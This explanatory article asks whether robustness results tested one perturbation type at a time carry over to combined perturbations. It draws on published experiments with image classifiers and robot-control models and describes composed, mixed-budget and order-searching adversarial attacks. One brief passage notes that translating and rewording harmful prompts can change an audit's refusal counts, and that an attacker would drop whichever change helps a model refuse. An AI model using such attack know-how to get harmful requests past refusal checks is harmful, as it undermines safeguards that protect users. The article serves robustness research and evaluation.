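# Do robustness guarantees checked one perturbation type at a time hold for combined perturbations?

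## What single-perturbation tests do and do not establish

Robustness testing checks whether a machine-learning model keeps giving the right answer when its input changes in ways that should not matter. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a slight rotation, and a harmful request is still harmful when translated into Portuguese. Testers usually apply one type of change at a time. For example, they rotate every picture in a test set and count the correct answers, then blur the original pictures and count again. Users and attackers may combine changes, so it matters whether good results on the separate tests carry over to inputs changed in several ways at once.

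Robustness guarantees checked one perturbation type at a time do not, in general, hold for combined perturbations. If a model passes separate tests on rotated pictures and blurred pictures, that is evidence about pictures with one of these changes, but the model has not been tested on pictures with both. It may fail on those pictures, do about as well as before, or occasionally succeed where one of the changes alone would have made it fail. Extra assumptions can justify extending the results to combined changes, and they may be reasonable in particular cases, but they need support from something other than the separate tests.

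### Perturbations and kinds of guarantee

A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave the correct answer or behaviour unchanged. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define it as a function of an input and an amount. For example, brightening adds the same number to every pixel, and shifting moves the image by a given number of rows and columns. A perturbation axis is one type of change, such as rotation, blur, rewording or translation. Severity is how far the change goes along its axis, and testers must choose a range for it, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees. Some axes have no natural unit. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, a study of robot-control models, put camera position, lighting and other physical changes on a common numerical scale, but for language they had only three grades of paraphrase.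 A single-axis test applies one perturbation type and holds everything else at its normal value. A compound perturbation applies two or more types to the same input.

People use the word "guarantee" for results of very different strength. The weakest is a measured pass rate, which is how often the model still succeeds when a tester applies chosen or random instances of the change. Robust accuracy is stronger. It is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation an attack algorithm finds in the allowed set. The algorithm can miss perturbations that cause errors, so the reported robust accuracy can be higher than the true value but not lower.

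A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no perturbation in the allowed set changes the model's answer. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), the allowed set is a ball around the input, so every image within distance ε of the original must receive the same label. A program that attempts such a proof can return a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion (*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, 2025). Certified accuracy counts only the test inputs with a correct answer and a completed proof, so it tends to underestimate robust accuracy. Some certificates hold only with high probability, including those from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), whose method takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

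A proof is stronger evidence than a spot check, but it doesn't necessarily cover a wider set of inputs. A proof about every pixel change of up to ε around an upright photograph does not cover the rotated photograph, because turning a picture by a few degrees moves its edges and changes many pixels by far more than ε. Proofs for one perturbation type therefore do not establish robustness to combined changes, and neither do spot checks.

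### Union and composition

With two perturbation types, "robust to both" can mean robust on their union or on their composition. The union is the set of inputs reachable by applying one type chosen from a list, and the composition is the set reachable by applying several types one after another. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) defines both sets for pixel noise and for rotation with shifting. Its union contains a ball of noisy versions around the original picture, plus the rotated and shifted versions without noise. Its composition contains a ball of noisy versions around every rotated and shifted version. If a tester allows 100 positions, including the original, the union consists of one ball and 99 separate points, while the composition consists of 100 balls.

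Much of the work on "multiple perturbations" concerns the union of perturbation types. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measure the error rate against an adversary who picks, for each input, the worst perturbation from any of the listed types. Even this adversary is hard to withstand, because training against one type can weaken a model against another. They warn that successes from separate models "may not compose", because an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type, may be robust to neither. Robustness to the union also doesn't establish robustness to composed perturbations, which apply several types to the same input. An image classifier that Rowe and colleagues trained on the union classified about 50% of its test images correctly under a union attack and 14% under a composed one.

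### The missing starting point

Write f(x) for the model's answer to an input x, and A and B for two perturbations. For the inputs x in the test set, the single-axis tests establish that

f(A(x)) = f(x) and f(B(x)) = f(x).

Robustness to the combined perturbation means that f(B(A(x))) = f(x). The test of A shows that f(A(x)) = f(x), so we still need to know that f(B(A(x))) = f(A(x)), meaning that applying B to A(x) does not change the output. The tests do not establish this because the tester applied B only to original inputs, never to A(x).

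If B left f's output unchanged at every possible input, testing A and B separately would be enough. A(x) is itself an input, so f(B(A(x))) = f(A(x)) = f(x). The same reasoning extends to any number of perturbations that each leave the output unchanged at every input. Software can sometimes guarantee this by design. For example, a text classifier that converts everything to lower case before processing it gives the same answer whatever the capitalisation, so a tester who has checked a reworded text can add random capitals without running another test.

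Learned robustness is seldom of this kind. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen distinguish local robustness, which concerns the neighbourhood of one input, from global robustness, which concerns all inputs. They point out that proving robustness in any number of neighbourhoods does not establish it in an unexamined one. They also point out that no non-trivial classifier keeps its answer for every input under a non-trivial perturbation, because some inputs lie close to the boundary between classes. For pixel noise, composition gives another reason: thousands of small steps can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a truck, so if no small step ever changed the label, the truck would still be labelled "cat".

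They restrict the claim to inputs that the model classifies with enough confidence, defined as the score of the chosen class minus the highest score of any other class. A classifier is δ-globally robust for a class if the perturbation never changes the answer for an input that the model places in that class with confidence of at least δ. The restriction makes the property attainable, but it also means that separate guarantees for A and B do not establish robustness to A followed by B. A leaves the class unchanged but may lower the confidence below δ, and then the guarantee for B no longer applies.

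### A toy score

Suppose a model passes an input when its score is at least 0, and the unmodified input scores 1.0. Blur and noise each subtract 0.6, so the image passes with either one alone, at 0.4, but fails with both, at −0.2. The failure doesn't require any interaction between blur and noise, because each lowers the score by its usual amount and the two reductions together exceed the margin of 1.0. A record of passes and failures doesn't show the shrinking margin, since 1.0 and 0.4 both count as a pass. A tester who kept the scores could have predicted the failure, provided that the reductions are additive.

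The harm from combined perturbations need not equal the sum of their separate harms. Blur and heavy image compression both destroy fine texture, so after blurring there may be none left for compression to remove. Darkening and overexposure can each cause errors alone but cancel out when combined. One change can also erase another, as when converting a picture to greyscale removes a red tint that would have caused an error. The order matters here, because a tint applied after the conversion remains.

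| Changes | Score with the first alone | Score with the second alone | Score with both | Result with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, then noise (costs add) | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | fail |
| Blur, then compression (the cue is already gone) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | pass |
| Darkening, then overexposure (they cancel) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | pass |
| Red tint, then greyscale (greyscale overwrites the tint) | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | pass |
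| Greyscale, then a sticker over the outline (both cues are gone) | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | fail |

The last row is a problem for testers because even a full record of scores from single-perturbation tests gives no warning of the combined failure. For example, a model might recognise a stop sign by either its colour or its outline. Greyscale removes the colour and a sticker hides the outline. Neither change alone lowers accuracy, but together they leave the model with no cue. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows part of this pattern in robot-control models. With the outside camera blacked out and the wrist camera still working, three models kept success rates of 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3%. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero. The experiment did not include blacking out the wrist camera alone, so it doesn't show how well the models would perform with only the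 outside view.

The correct answer also has to stay the same under the combined perturbations. A digit may be legible after either blurring or shrinking but illegible to people after both, in which case misreading it is not a robustness failure. Testers establish one change at a time that the correct answer stays the same, so they have to check this again on the combined inputs before counting an error against the model.

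### From single inputs to rates

Published results are mostly percentages over a test set, and three of these are easy to confuse. The independence prediction is the product of the single-axis success rates, used to predict the share of inputs that pass every single-axis test. The single-axis conjunction is the measured share that pass every single-axis test, and computing it requires a record of which inputs failed which test. The simultaneous success rate is the measured share that succeed when all the perturbations are applied together.

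Sawada and Kasahara illustrate the difference with an invented example of six starting positions for a robot and six perturbations. Three of the perturbations cause one failure each, all at different positions, and the other three cause none. The product of the six success rates is (5/6)³, or 0.579. The robot succeeds from three positions in all six single-perturbation tests, so the conjunction is 0.500. Under all six perturbations at once, it succeeds from two positions, a rate of 0.333. The drop from 0.579 to 0.500 comes from how the failures are spread over the positions, and anyone with the paired single-axis records can compute it. Measuring the further drop to 0.333 requires running the combined condition.

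Whether the product is too high or too low depends on that spread. For two tests, the rate of passing both minus the product of the separate pass rates equals the covariance of the two outcomes, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows for systems built from several components. If some inputs are harder than others and tend to fail both tests, the covariance is positive and the product is too low. In the invented robot example, the failures fall on different inputs, so the product is too high.

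Multiplying the single-axis success rates also counts the same ordinary failures once for every axis. If a model fails on 10% of unmodified inputs and two perturbations change nothing, each single-axis rate is 90% and the product is 81%, but 90% of inputs pass under both perturbations. Fei and colleagues use a measure that avoids this. Their gap is negative exactly when the success rate under both perturbations is lower than a benchmark, the product of the two single-perturbation rates divided by the unperturbed rate. In the example, the benchmark is 90%, which matches the actual rate.

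None of these rates shows what happened to a particular input, so Sawada and Kasahara name two kinds of changed outcome. An emergent failure is an input that passes every single-axis test but fails under the same perturbations combined, like the picture with blur and noise. A compensated success is an input that fails at least one single-axis test but succeeds under the combination, like the tinted picture turned grey. The simultaneous success rate minus the single-axis conjunction equals the rate of compensated successes minus the rate of emergent failures, so the two kinds can cancel out. Suppose 80 of 100 inputs pass every single-axis test, 15 of those 80 fail under the combination, and 15 of the other 20 succeed. The conjunction and the simultaneous success rate are then both 80%, although 30 inputs changed outcome. In their robot experiment, as many as 29% of the matched cases changed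 outcome while the difference between these two rates was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### What the separate rates pin down

Outsiders often have only the pass rate for each test, with no record of which inputs failed. These rates bound the single-axis conjunction, the share of inputs that pass every single-axis test, but do not determine it. With k tests, the conjunction is at least the sum of the rates minus (k − 1), or zero if that is negative, and at most the lowest single rate. Suppose three tests each have a 95% pass rate. If no input fails more than one test, 15% of inputs fail a test and 85% pass all three. If the same 5% fail every test, 95% pass all three. Assuming independence gives an estimate of 0.95³, or 85.7%, which can be too high by at most 0.7 percentage points but too low by as much as 9.3. The interval widens with more tests. With ten at 95%, the conjunction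 can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and the independence estimate is 59.9%.

The same bounds apply to robust accuracy against a union of perturbation types, because a model withstands the union at a given input exactly when it passes a worst-case test for each type separately at that input.

The simultaneous success rate can be below the lower bound or above the upper bound. Both bounds come from counting how the results of the single-axis tests overlap, but the combined run is a new test on new inputs. If every picture in a test set behaves like the one with blur and noise, each single-axis rate and the conjunction are 100%, but the simultaneous rate is zero. If every picture behaves like the tinted one, the rate for the tint alone is zero, so the conjunction is too, but the simultaneous rate is 100%.

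There are measured cases on both sides. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions, reports a "weakest-single gap", which is the success rate under a combination minus the lowest rate under any of its parts. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 69.6% of runs when the fit between an object and its container changed, and in 94.2% when the colour of objects changed. Given those rates, the conjunction (success under each change separately) must be at least 63.8%. Under both changes together, the model succeeded in 12.5% of runs, a gap of −57.1 points. Part of this fall may come from how the combined scenes were set up. All five models tested scored between 9% and 13% in every combination that included the container change. The evaluation has eight tasks, so these figures would fit models succeeding at one task and always failing the other seven.

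The same model succeeded in 17.6% of runs with an obstacle near the spot where the robot should put its load, and in 62.9% with a sudden displacement of the robot's joints. With both, it succeeded in 60.0% of runs, 42.4 points more than with the obstacle alone. The four other models also did better with both disturbances than with the harder one alone. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not explain why. The benchmark sets the timing and release of each disturbance case by case, so the obstacle may have interfered less in the combined runs.

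### Worst-case searches and fixed combinations

Such a reversal cannot occur in a complete worst-case search if each change can have severity zero. The composition of blur and noise then contains every picture with blur alone and every picture with noise alone, so the attacker can still use anything that defeats the model on one axis, as well as combinations of the two. True robust accuracy against the composition is therefore no higher than against the union, which in turn is no higher than against the single axis on which the model is weakest. The sets of Rowe and colleagues meet the zero-severity condition because they permit a rotation of zero degrees and noise of size zero.

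Real searches are incomplete, and a weak search over a large set of perturbations can find fewer failures than a good search over a small one. Rowe and colleagues, for example, first search for the most damaging rotation and shift, then add noise only to the resulting image. They note that this assumes the rotation and shift that do the most damage without noise also do the most damage with it. If a model scores higher under a combination of perturbations than under one of them alone, the search over the combination probably missed failures.

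A test that applies the same combination of changes to every input does not test each change alone. If it tints every picture and then converts it to greyscale, it includes no pictures that are only tinted, and the model can score higher than it would on those. Similarly, an auditor who translates and rewords every harmful prompt could find more refusals than under translation alone. That result applies to prompts with both changes, but it does not protect against an attacker, who will leave out the rewording if it helps the model refuse.

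The severity of each perturbation also matters. Full blur with full noise lowers the toy score by 1.2, but half the blur with half the noise lowers it by 0.6 if the reduction is proportional to severity, which is no more than either does alone at full strength. Tramèr and Boneh study an adversary with a shared limit on total perturbation, who uses a fraction of it on one type and the rest on another. For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the input features with a threshold, they prove that an adversary who mixes two types of bounded pixel noise in this way does no more damage than one who chooses a single type for each input, so robustness to the union of the two types is enough. The result does not extend to pixel noise mixed with rotations and shifts. In their simplified statistical model, such mixtures can defeat a linear classifier more often than the union does, even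 though the adversary never applies both types at full strength.

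## Pixel noise combined with rotation and shifting

Early methods for making image classifiers robust mostly dealt with one perturbation type at a time. They usually used adversarial training. For each training picture, an attack algorithm searches for the perturbation that most increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the perturbed picture.

Tramèr and Boneh showed that training a model against one perturbation type can leave it vulnerable to another. They tested two types on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The first was bounded pixel noise, which changes each pixel by at most ε. The second was a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction. A model trained on noise withstood noise on 91.4% of test digits, and a model trained on rotation and shifting withstood rotation and shifting on 94.6%. When the attacker could choose between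 the two types, these scores fell to 0.2% and 0.0%, respectively.

They then trained one model on both types, using whichever perturbation raised the error more for each picture. It scored 89.6% against noise, 85.6% against rotation and shifting, and 83.8% against the union. Without a trade-off between the two types, a single model could have matched the lower of the two specialists' scores, 91.4%, on the union. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the corresponding model reached 65.7%, compared with a possible 71.0%.

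The two attacks mostly fooled the MNIST model on the same digits. Given its two single-axis scores, the union score could be anywhere from 75.2% to 85.6%, and would be 76.7% if the failures were independent. The measured score was 83.8%, near the top of that range. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some pictures are easier to classify robustly whatever the perturbation type.

Training against three types of noise was harder. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) defined each type by a different limit: the largest change to any pixel (0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1), the Euclidean length of the whole change (2.0), or the sum of the absolute changes (10). An MNIST model trained only on the per-pixel type had 90.3% accuracy against that type, but 3.7% when the attacker could choose any of the three types for each picture. The paper's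 method tries a step of each type at every stage of the attack and keeps the most damaging one. Training with this method raised accuracy against any of the three types to 58.4%, compared with 42.1% for training on the worst type for each picture and 34.9% for training on all three types equally.

Their best model scored 62.7%, 67.9% and 65.0% against the three types separately. If its failures were independent, it would have withstood all three on only 27.7% of pictures. The actual figure was 58.4%, so its failures overlapped too. The attack may switch between types during its search, but the final picture always stays within the limit for one type, so the 58.4% measures robustness to the union, not to combined noise.

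### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that a trade-off can be unavoidable, using a simplified statistical model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y most of the time, say in 95% of cases. Each of the other features is a random number with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small, on the order of 1/√d for d features. A single one of these weak features is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of the weak features predicts it with over 99% accuracy once η is at least 3/√d.

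Noise of size 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that together they indicate the wrong class, but it barely affects the strong feature, which has size 1. Rotation and shifting can move the strong feature to any of N positions, where it is hard to find among the weak ones. Rearranging the weak features makes no difference because they are interchangeable. A classifier can resist noise by relying on the strong feature, or resist rotation and shifting by ignoring those N positions and using the weak features elsewhere, but it cannot do both.

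For a version in which the strong feature is normally distributed around y, Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), which approaches the error of random guessing as N grows. They estimated the bound numerically for N = 49 (shifts of up to 3 pixels), at least 200 weak features and η = 2/√d. In this setting, using a different classifier for each attack can keep the error below 10% on both, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%. They note that real data are much more complicated than this model, so the proof does not show that image classifiers must face the same trade-off.

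### When mixing perturbations helps an attacker

An attacker who splits one budget between noise and a rotation and shift can do better against a linear classifier than one who uses the whole budget on either type alone. Splitting the budget between two types of bounded noise gives no such advantage. Tramèr and Boneh prove the advantage for noise combined with rotation and shifting when N is greater than 2 and the classifier's weights are all positive, with the largest on the strong feature.

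Their proof constructs an input that only the mixed attack can defeat. Suppose the input passes with a score of 1.1, and that noise at its full limit and moving the strong feature to its worst reachable position each lower the score by 1.0. Either attack alone leaves a score of 0.1, so the input still passes. But if the worst position is right next to the original one, the move uses only 2/N of the budget and leaves the rest for noise. With N = 49, the noise lowers the score by another 0.96, to −0.86. The mixed attack succeeds because noise lowers a linear classifier's score in proportion to the amount of noise, while a small movement can lower it as much as a large one.

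Mixing two types of noise can also help an attacker against non-linear classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh describe a setting where a non-linear classifier is at least 65% accurate when the attacker can use either per-pixel noise or noise with a limited sum, but no classifier can beat 50% when the attacker can mix the two. The attacker uses two thirds of the per-pixel limit to bring the mean of every weak feature to zero, and one third of the limit on the sum to set the strong feature to zero. The resulting input contains no information about the label, so it is debatable whether a wrong answer counts as a robustness failure.

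Tramèr and Boneh ran the mixed attack on the networks they had trained on unions of perturbation types. With noise and rotation sharing one budget, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST result is well below 75.2%, the smallest share of digits that could have passed both single-perturbation tests. Mixing two types of noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. They regard this smaller drop as consistent with their result for linear classifiers.

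### Full noise on a rotated picture

Rowe and colleagues objected that a shared budget restricts the attacker unrealistically, because faint noise is as hard to see on a rotated picture as on an upright one. Their composed attack allows both perturbations at full strength. It rotates the picture by up to 30 degrees, shifts it by up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically, and then adds noise. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise is at most 0.031 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

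No linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against combined noise and shifting in the statistical model of Tsipras and colleagues. This theorem assumes that the data has d features in total, with d at least 24, and that one strong feature matches the label with probability at least 1/2. The attack can add noise of size 2η, with η at least 1/√d, and move the strong feature to any of d/8 positions.

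A short version of the argument shows how the two perturbations work together. A linear classifier multiplies each position's value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The attacker moves the strong feature to the reachable position with the smallest weight, w. If w is zero or negative, the strong feature no longer helps the classifier. If w is positive, the strong feature contributes at most w to the score for the correct class, and noise reduces this by 2ηw. At least N − 1 weak features have weights of w or more, and after the noise each of them lowers the score by at least ηw on average. The expected score is therefore at most

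w[1 − 2η − (N − 1)η] = w[1 − (N + 1)η].

If (N + 1)η is at least 1, the expected score is zero or negative and the classifier does no better than guessing. To be robust to movement, the classifier has to put weight on all N positions, which lets noise in the weak features outweigh the strong one.

With η = 1/√d and N = d/8, the condition requires at least 47 features rather than 24, because the published proof contains a sign error. The difference hardly matters for images. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so η is at least 1/28, and even with N = 49 the product (N + 1)η is about 1.8.

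Each attack alone leaves one kind of feature usable. Against noise alone, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is as accurate as that feature, for example 95%. Against movement alone, a classifier that uses only the weak features outside the reachable positions is about 99.7% accurate when η = 3/√d and N = d/8. These are two different classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh proved a trade-off in nearly the same setting, so a single classifier could hardly pass both the noise test and the movement test. The theorem therefore shows that robustness to the composition is hard to achieve, but it does not give an example of a model that passes the separate tests and fails the combined one.

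Rowe and colleagues contrast the 50% limit with the accuracy of over 99% that a linear classifier can reach on unmodified inputs. But that classifier relies on the average of the weak features, and Tsipras and colleagues showed that noise of size 2η alone reduces its accuracy to below 1%. Most of the contrast therefore comes from noise alone, not from combining noise with movement.

### Five ways of training

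The experiments of Rowe and colleagues do include models that pass separate tests and fail the combined one. They trained neural networks with an existing method called TRADES, which penalises errors on the original picture and, with a weight β, changes in the model's output when the picture is perturbed. A larger β puts more emphasis on stability. The training variants differ in which perturbations they use:

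- noise only
- rotation and shifting only
- the union, using whichever of the two changes the output more
- the composition, with noise added to a rotated and shifted picture
- alternating, which chooses at random for each picture between noise, rotation with shifting, and their composition.

To attack the trained models, they tried every combination of 12 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts on each picture, 300 in all. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that gradient-based methods, which follow the slope of the model's error, do not reliably find the worst rotation or shift, which makes this kind of exhaustive search useful. For noise, they used Adaptive AutoAttack, a strong gradient-based attack. The combined attack adds noise only to the most damaging of the 300 versions, so true accuracy under combined perturbations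 may be lower than reported.

The CIFAR-10 results, as percentages of test pictures classified correctly, were:

| Training | β | Unmodified | Noise | Rotation and shift | Union | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 93.68 | 0.00 | 25.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noise only | 3 | 86.36 | 51.20 | 15.50 | 9.53 | 2.51 |
| Noise only | 6 | 84.92 | 53.01 | 18.51 | 10.55 | 3.52 |
| Rotation and shift only | 3 | 95.46 | 0.00 | 82.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
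| Rotation and shift only | 6 | 94.91 | 0.00 | 81.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Union | 3 | 86.42 | 47.91 | 76.14 | 46.46 | 7.01 |
| Union | 6 | 84.72 | 50.66 | 77.39 | 49.86 | 14.25 |
| Composition | 3 | 83.81 | 40.32 | 73.63 | 40.02 | 25.79 |
| Composition | 6 | 82.77 | 39.84 | 68.01 | 38.62 | 19.40 |
| Alternating | 3 | 85.49 | 48.53 | 77.87 | 48.28 | 33.31 |
| Alternating | 6 | 83.65 | 49.45 | 76.01 | 49.17 | 35.33 |

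The union-trained model with β = 3 scored 47.91% against noise and 76.14% against rotation and shifting. Given these scores, at least 24.1% of pictures must pass both tests, and 36.5% would pass both if failures were independent. The measured union score was higher, at 46.46%, because the failures overlapped more than they would by chance. Accuracy under the composed attack was 7.01%, so about 39% of all test pictures were emergent failures, which withstood the separate attacks but not the composed one. These were roughly 85% of the pictures that withstood the separate attacks.

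The most useful comparison for an auditor is between the β = 6 model trained on the union and the one trained by alternating. The union-trained model did slightly better on unmodified pictures, against noise, against rotation and shifting, and against the union, but on the composition it scored 14.25% while the alternating model scored 35.33%. An auditor who had only the first four results would have rated the models almost equal and slightly favored the union-trained one.

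The gap between these two kinds of training also appears on MNIST:

| Training | β | Unmodified | Noise | Rotation and shift | Union | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 3 | 99.28 | 92.21 | 95.00 | 91.00 | 39.72 |
| Union | 6 | 99.22 | 92.49 | 94.99 | 91.25 | 44.52 |
| Composition | 3 | 98.65 | 91.03 | 93.09 | 88.93 | 59.28 |
| Composition | 6 | 98.23 | 90.62 | 92.21 | 88.25 | 58.21 |
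| Alternating | 3 | 98.94 | 92.33 | 94.05 | 90.59 | 58.68 |
| Alternating | 6 | 98.73 | 92.19 | 93.60 | 90.33 | 61.74 |

The union-trained model with β = 3 passed each separate test on more than 92% of digits but withstood the composed attack on fewer than 40%.

Rowe and colleagues conclude that alternating training works best against composed attacks. The evidence is strong on CIFAR-10, where alternating training beat training on the composition alone by 7.5 points at β = 3 and 15.9 at β = 6. On MNIST, the composition-trained model did slightly better at β = 3 and led by 55.61% to 49.47% at β = 1. Rowe and colleagues used the same random seed for every model, so the tables don't show how much the scores vary between training runs. The advantage of alternating over union training is better supported, because it was at least 17 points on both datasets at every β tested.

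To look for an explanation, they measured how far each model's output scores moved on 128 CIFAR-10 pictures. Among the models with some resistance to noise, the alternating one was the most stable under rotation and shifting, and it stayed stable when they added noise. The model trained only on rotation and shifting was even more stable under those changes but scored zero on the composition, so stability under rotation was not enough by itself.

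### Is the composed attack just a larger perturbation?

The composed attack can use both the full noise limit and the full rotation limit, so some of the fall may occur simply because it perturbs the picture more. Rowe and colleagues did not test a single perturbation type at increased strength, such as noise at twice the limit, so their results do not show how much of the fall a larger perturbation of one type would have caused.

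Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attack partly addresses the objection, because accuracy fell even when the two perturbations shared one budget. But their budget by convention treats half the noise limit plus a 15-degree rotation as equal in size to the full noise limit or a 30-degree rotation, and nothing in the experiment shows that these are equally severe.

Pixel distances are no better as a common scale. Rowe and colleagues scaled, rotated and shifted the CIFAR-10 test pictures and found that none of the altered pictures stayed within standard noise limits around the originals, although people would still recognise them. Adding noise to a rotated picture increases its largest pixel difference from the original by at most 0.031, yet it reduced the accuracy of the β = 3 union-trained model from 76.14% to 7.01%.

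Size also cannot explain why the two β = 6 models differed by 21 points on the combined attack. Both faced the same attack with the same limits and had nearly equal scores on every separate test. If attack strength and single-axis scores determined the combined result, the models would have scored about the same. The difference came from training, which included composed perturbations in about a third of the alternating model's examples and in none of the union-trained model's.

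Noise and rotation might each reduce the union-trained model's margin separately, as blur and noise do in the toy score, or they might interact inside the model. The accuracy tables can't be used to tell which is true because they record only passes and failures. The failures matter to an auditor either way, because the composed pictures still show the same objects.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later work has only gradually improved robustness to unions of noise types. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several specialised sub-networks and chooses between them for each input. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it correctly classified 18.23% of pictures under the union of the three noise types studied by Maini and colleagues. Their method scored 15.21% in the same comparison, and the best competing method scored 15.86%. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, *Robust CurveMoE* scored 39.65%,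 compared with 37.52% for the best competitor.

Testing against only one noise type still overstates robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers. Their worst-case accuracy over several noise types was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than their accuracy against per-pixel noise alone. Models trained on per-pixel noise were most vulnerable to noise that limits the total change across all pixels.

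Training against more types also takes more computation. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that choose one attack type at random at each step, or focus on the types the model is weakest against. Tracking these weaknesses adds substantial computation when there are many types.

Some results for one noise type carry over to others. According to *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Croce and Hein showed that training against per-pixel noise and noise with a limited sum can also protect a model against the types in between, such as noise with a limited Euclidean length. They also derived certificates for the whole family from certificates for those two types. The mathematical relationship between the noise limits provides the extra assumption needed to extend results from separate tests,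 but it does not cover rotation.

Another approach is to build some of the robustness into the network. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) tested image classifiers whose internal features rotate or rescale along with the picture. These classifiers resisted adversarial noise better than standard networks, without any adversarial training. Such symmetry may not be reliable against combined perturbations, though, since Rowe and colleagues' most rotation-stable models had no resistance to noise.

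Training directly on combinations has helped with milder changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes two image generators, one trained to alter brightness and the other contrast. Applying one after the other produced training images with both changes. Classifiers trained on these images were nearly 25% more robust to the combination than the baseline methods.

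## Colour changes, rotation and noise applied in sequence

Training on combinations gets harder as the number of perturbation types grows, because there are more strengths to choose and more possible orders. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) attacked image classifiers with up to six perturbations on the same picture, then trained classifiers to withstand them. They call every perturbation except noise "semantic".

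| Perturbation | Effect | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | moves every colour around the colour wheel | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | multiplies the colourfulness | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | adds the same amount to every pixel value (scale 0 to 1) | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | multiplies every pixel value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | turns the picture about its centre | −10° to 10° |
| Noise | changes each pixel value separately | up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet |

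The hue range covers the whole colour wheel, so a red car can turn green. This rarely matters for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs include some that people tell apart partly by colour, such as lemons and oranges. Hsiung and colleagues show examples of altered pictures but report no test with human viewers, so some errors under hue changes may not be robustness failures.

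### Searching for strengths and an order

The attacker has full access to the network and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a starting order, and a random strength within the allowed range for each perturbation.
2. Apply the first perturbation and calculate whether raising or lowering its strength would increase the model's error.
3. Move the strength one step in that direction, stopping at the limit of the range. Repeat this ten times.
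4. Pass the altered picture to the next perturbation and tune its strength in the same way.
5. After the last perturbation, update the order and run another round, up to five in all. Stop as soon as the model makes a mistake.

Tuning all the strengths together usually found fewer failures than tuning them one at a time, even though it lets an early choice take later perturbations into account. With all six perturbations, joint tuning fooled a noise-robust CIFAR-10 model on 72.0% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, compared with 95.8% for tuning one strength at a time. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that the joint search has too many variables to optimise well.

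Six perturbations can be applied in 720 orders. To avoid trying them all, the algorithm uses a table of weights with a row for each position in the sequence and a column for each perturbation. At each position, it applies all six perturbations separately and blends the resulting pictures according to the weights in that row. The model's error then varies smoothly with the weights, so the algorithm can adjust the weights to increase the error. It rescales the table so that every row and column adds up to 1, and then assigns one perturbation to each position. *FreeAugment* (2024) uses a similar technique to choose the order of transformations for training pictures.

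### Why the order matters

Two neighbouring pixels with values of 0.85 and 0.95 form a faint edge. Brightening by 0.2 would take both above the maximum of 1, so both become 1 and the edge disappears. Multiplying by 0.7 then makes both 0.7. If the multiplication comes first, the values become 0.595 and 0.665, and brightening raises them to 0.795 and 0.865, so the edge remains. The order also affects pixels that never reach the maximum. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.49 if brightened first and 0.55 if multiplied first.

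Hsiung and colleagues tested the effect of order on ImageNet by pairing noise with each of five semantic perturbations. Changing the hue and then adding noise fooled the noise-robust model on 72.3% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, compared with 64.6% for the reverse order. With contrast, the figures were 58.2% and 48.8%. In all five pairs, the attack did more damage when noise came last, perhaps because the attacker could then fit the noise to the final picture. Order made less difference to a model trained on combinations, changing the rate by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the noise-robust model.

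Across all the models tested, with and without noise in the combination, the learned order raised the attack success rate by an average of 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet compared with a random order. For the noise-robust CIFAR-10 model under all six perturbations, accuracy was 10.8% with random orders and 3.7% with learned ones. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the paper specifies a limit of five rounds only for the learned order.

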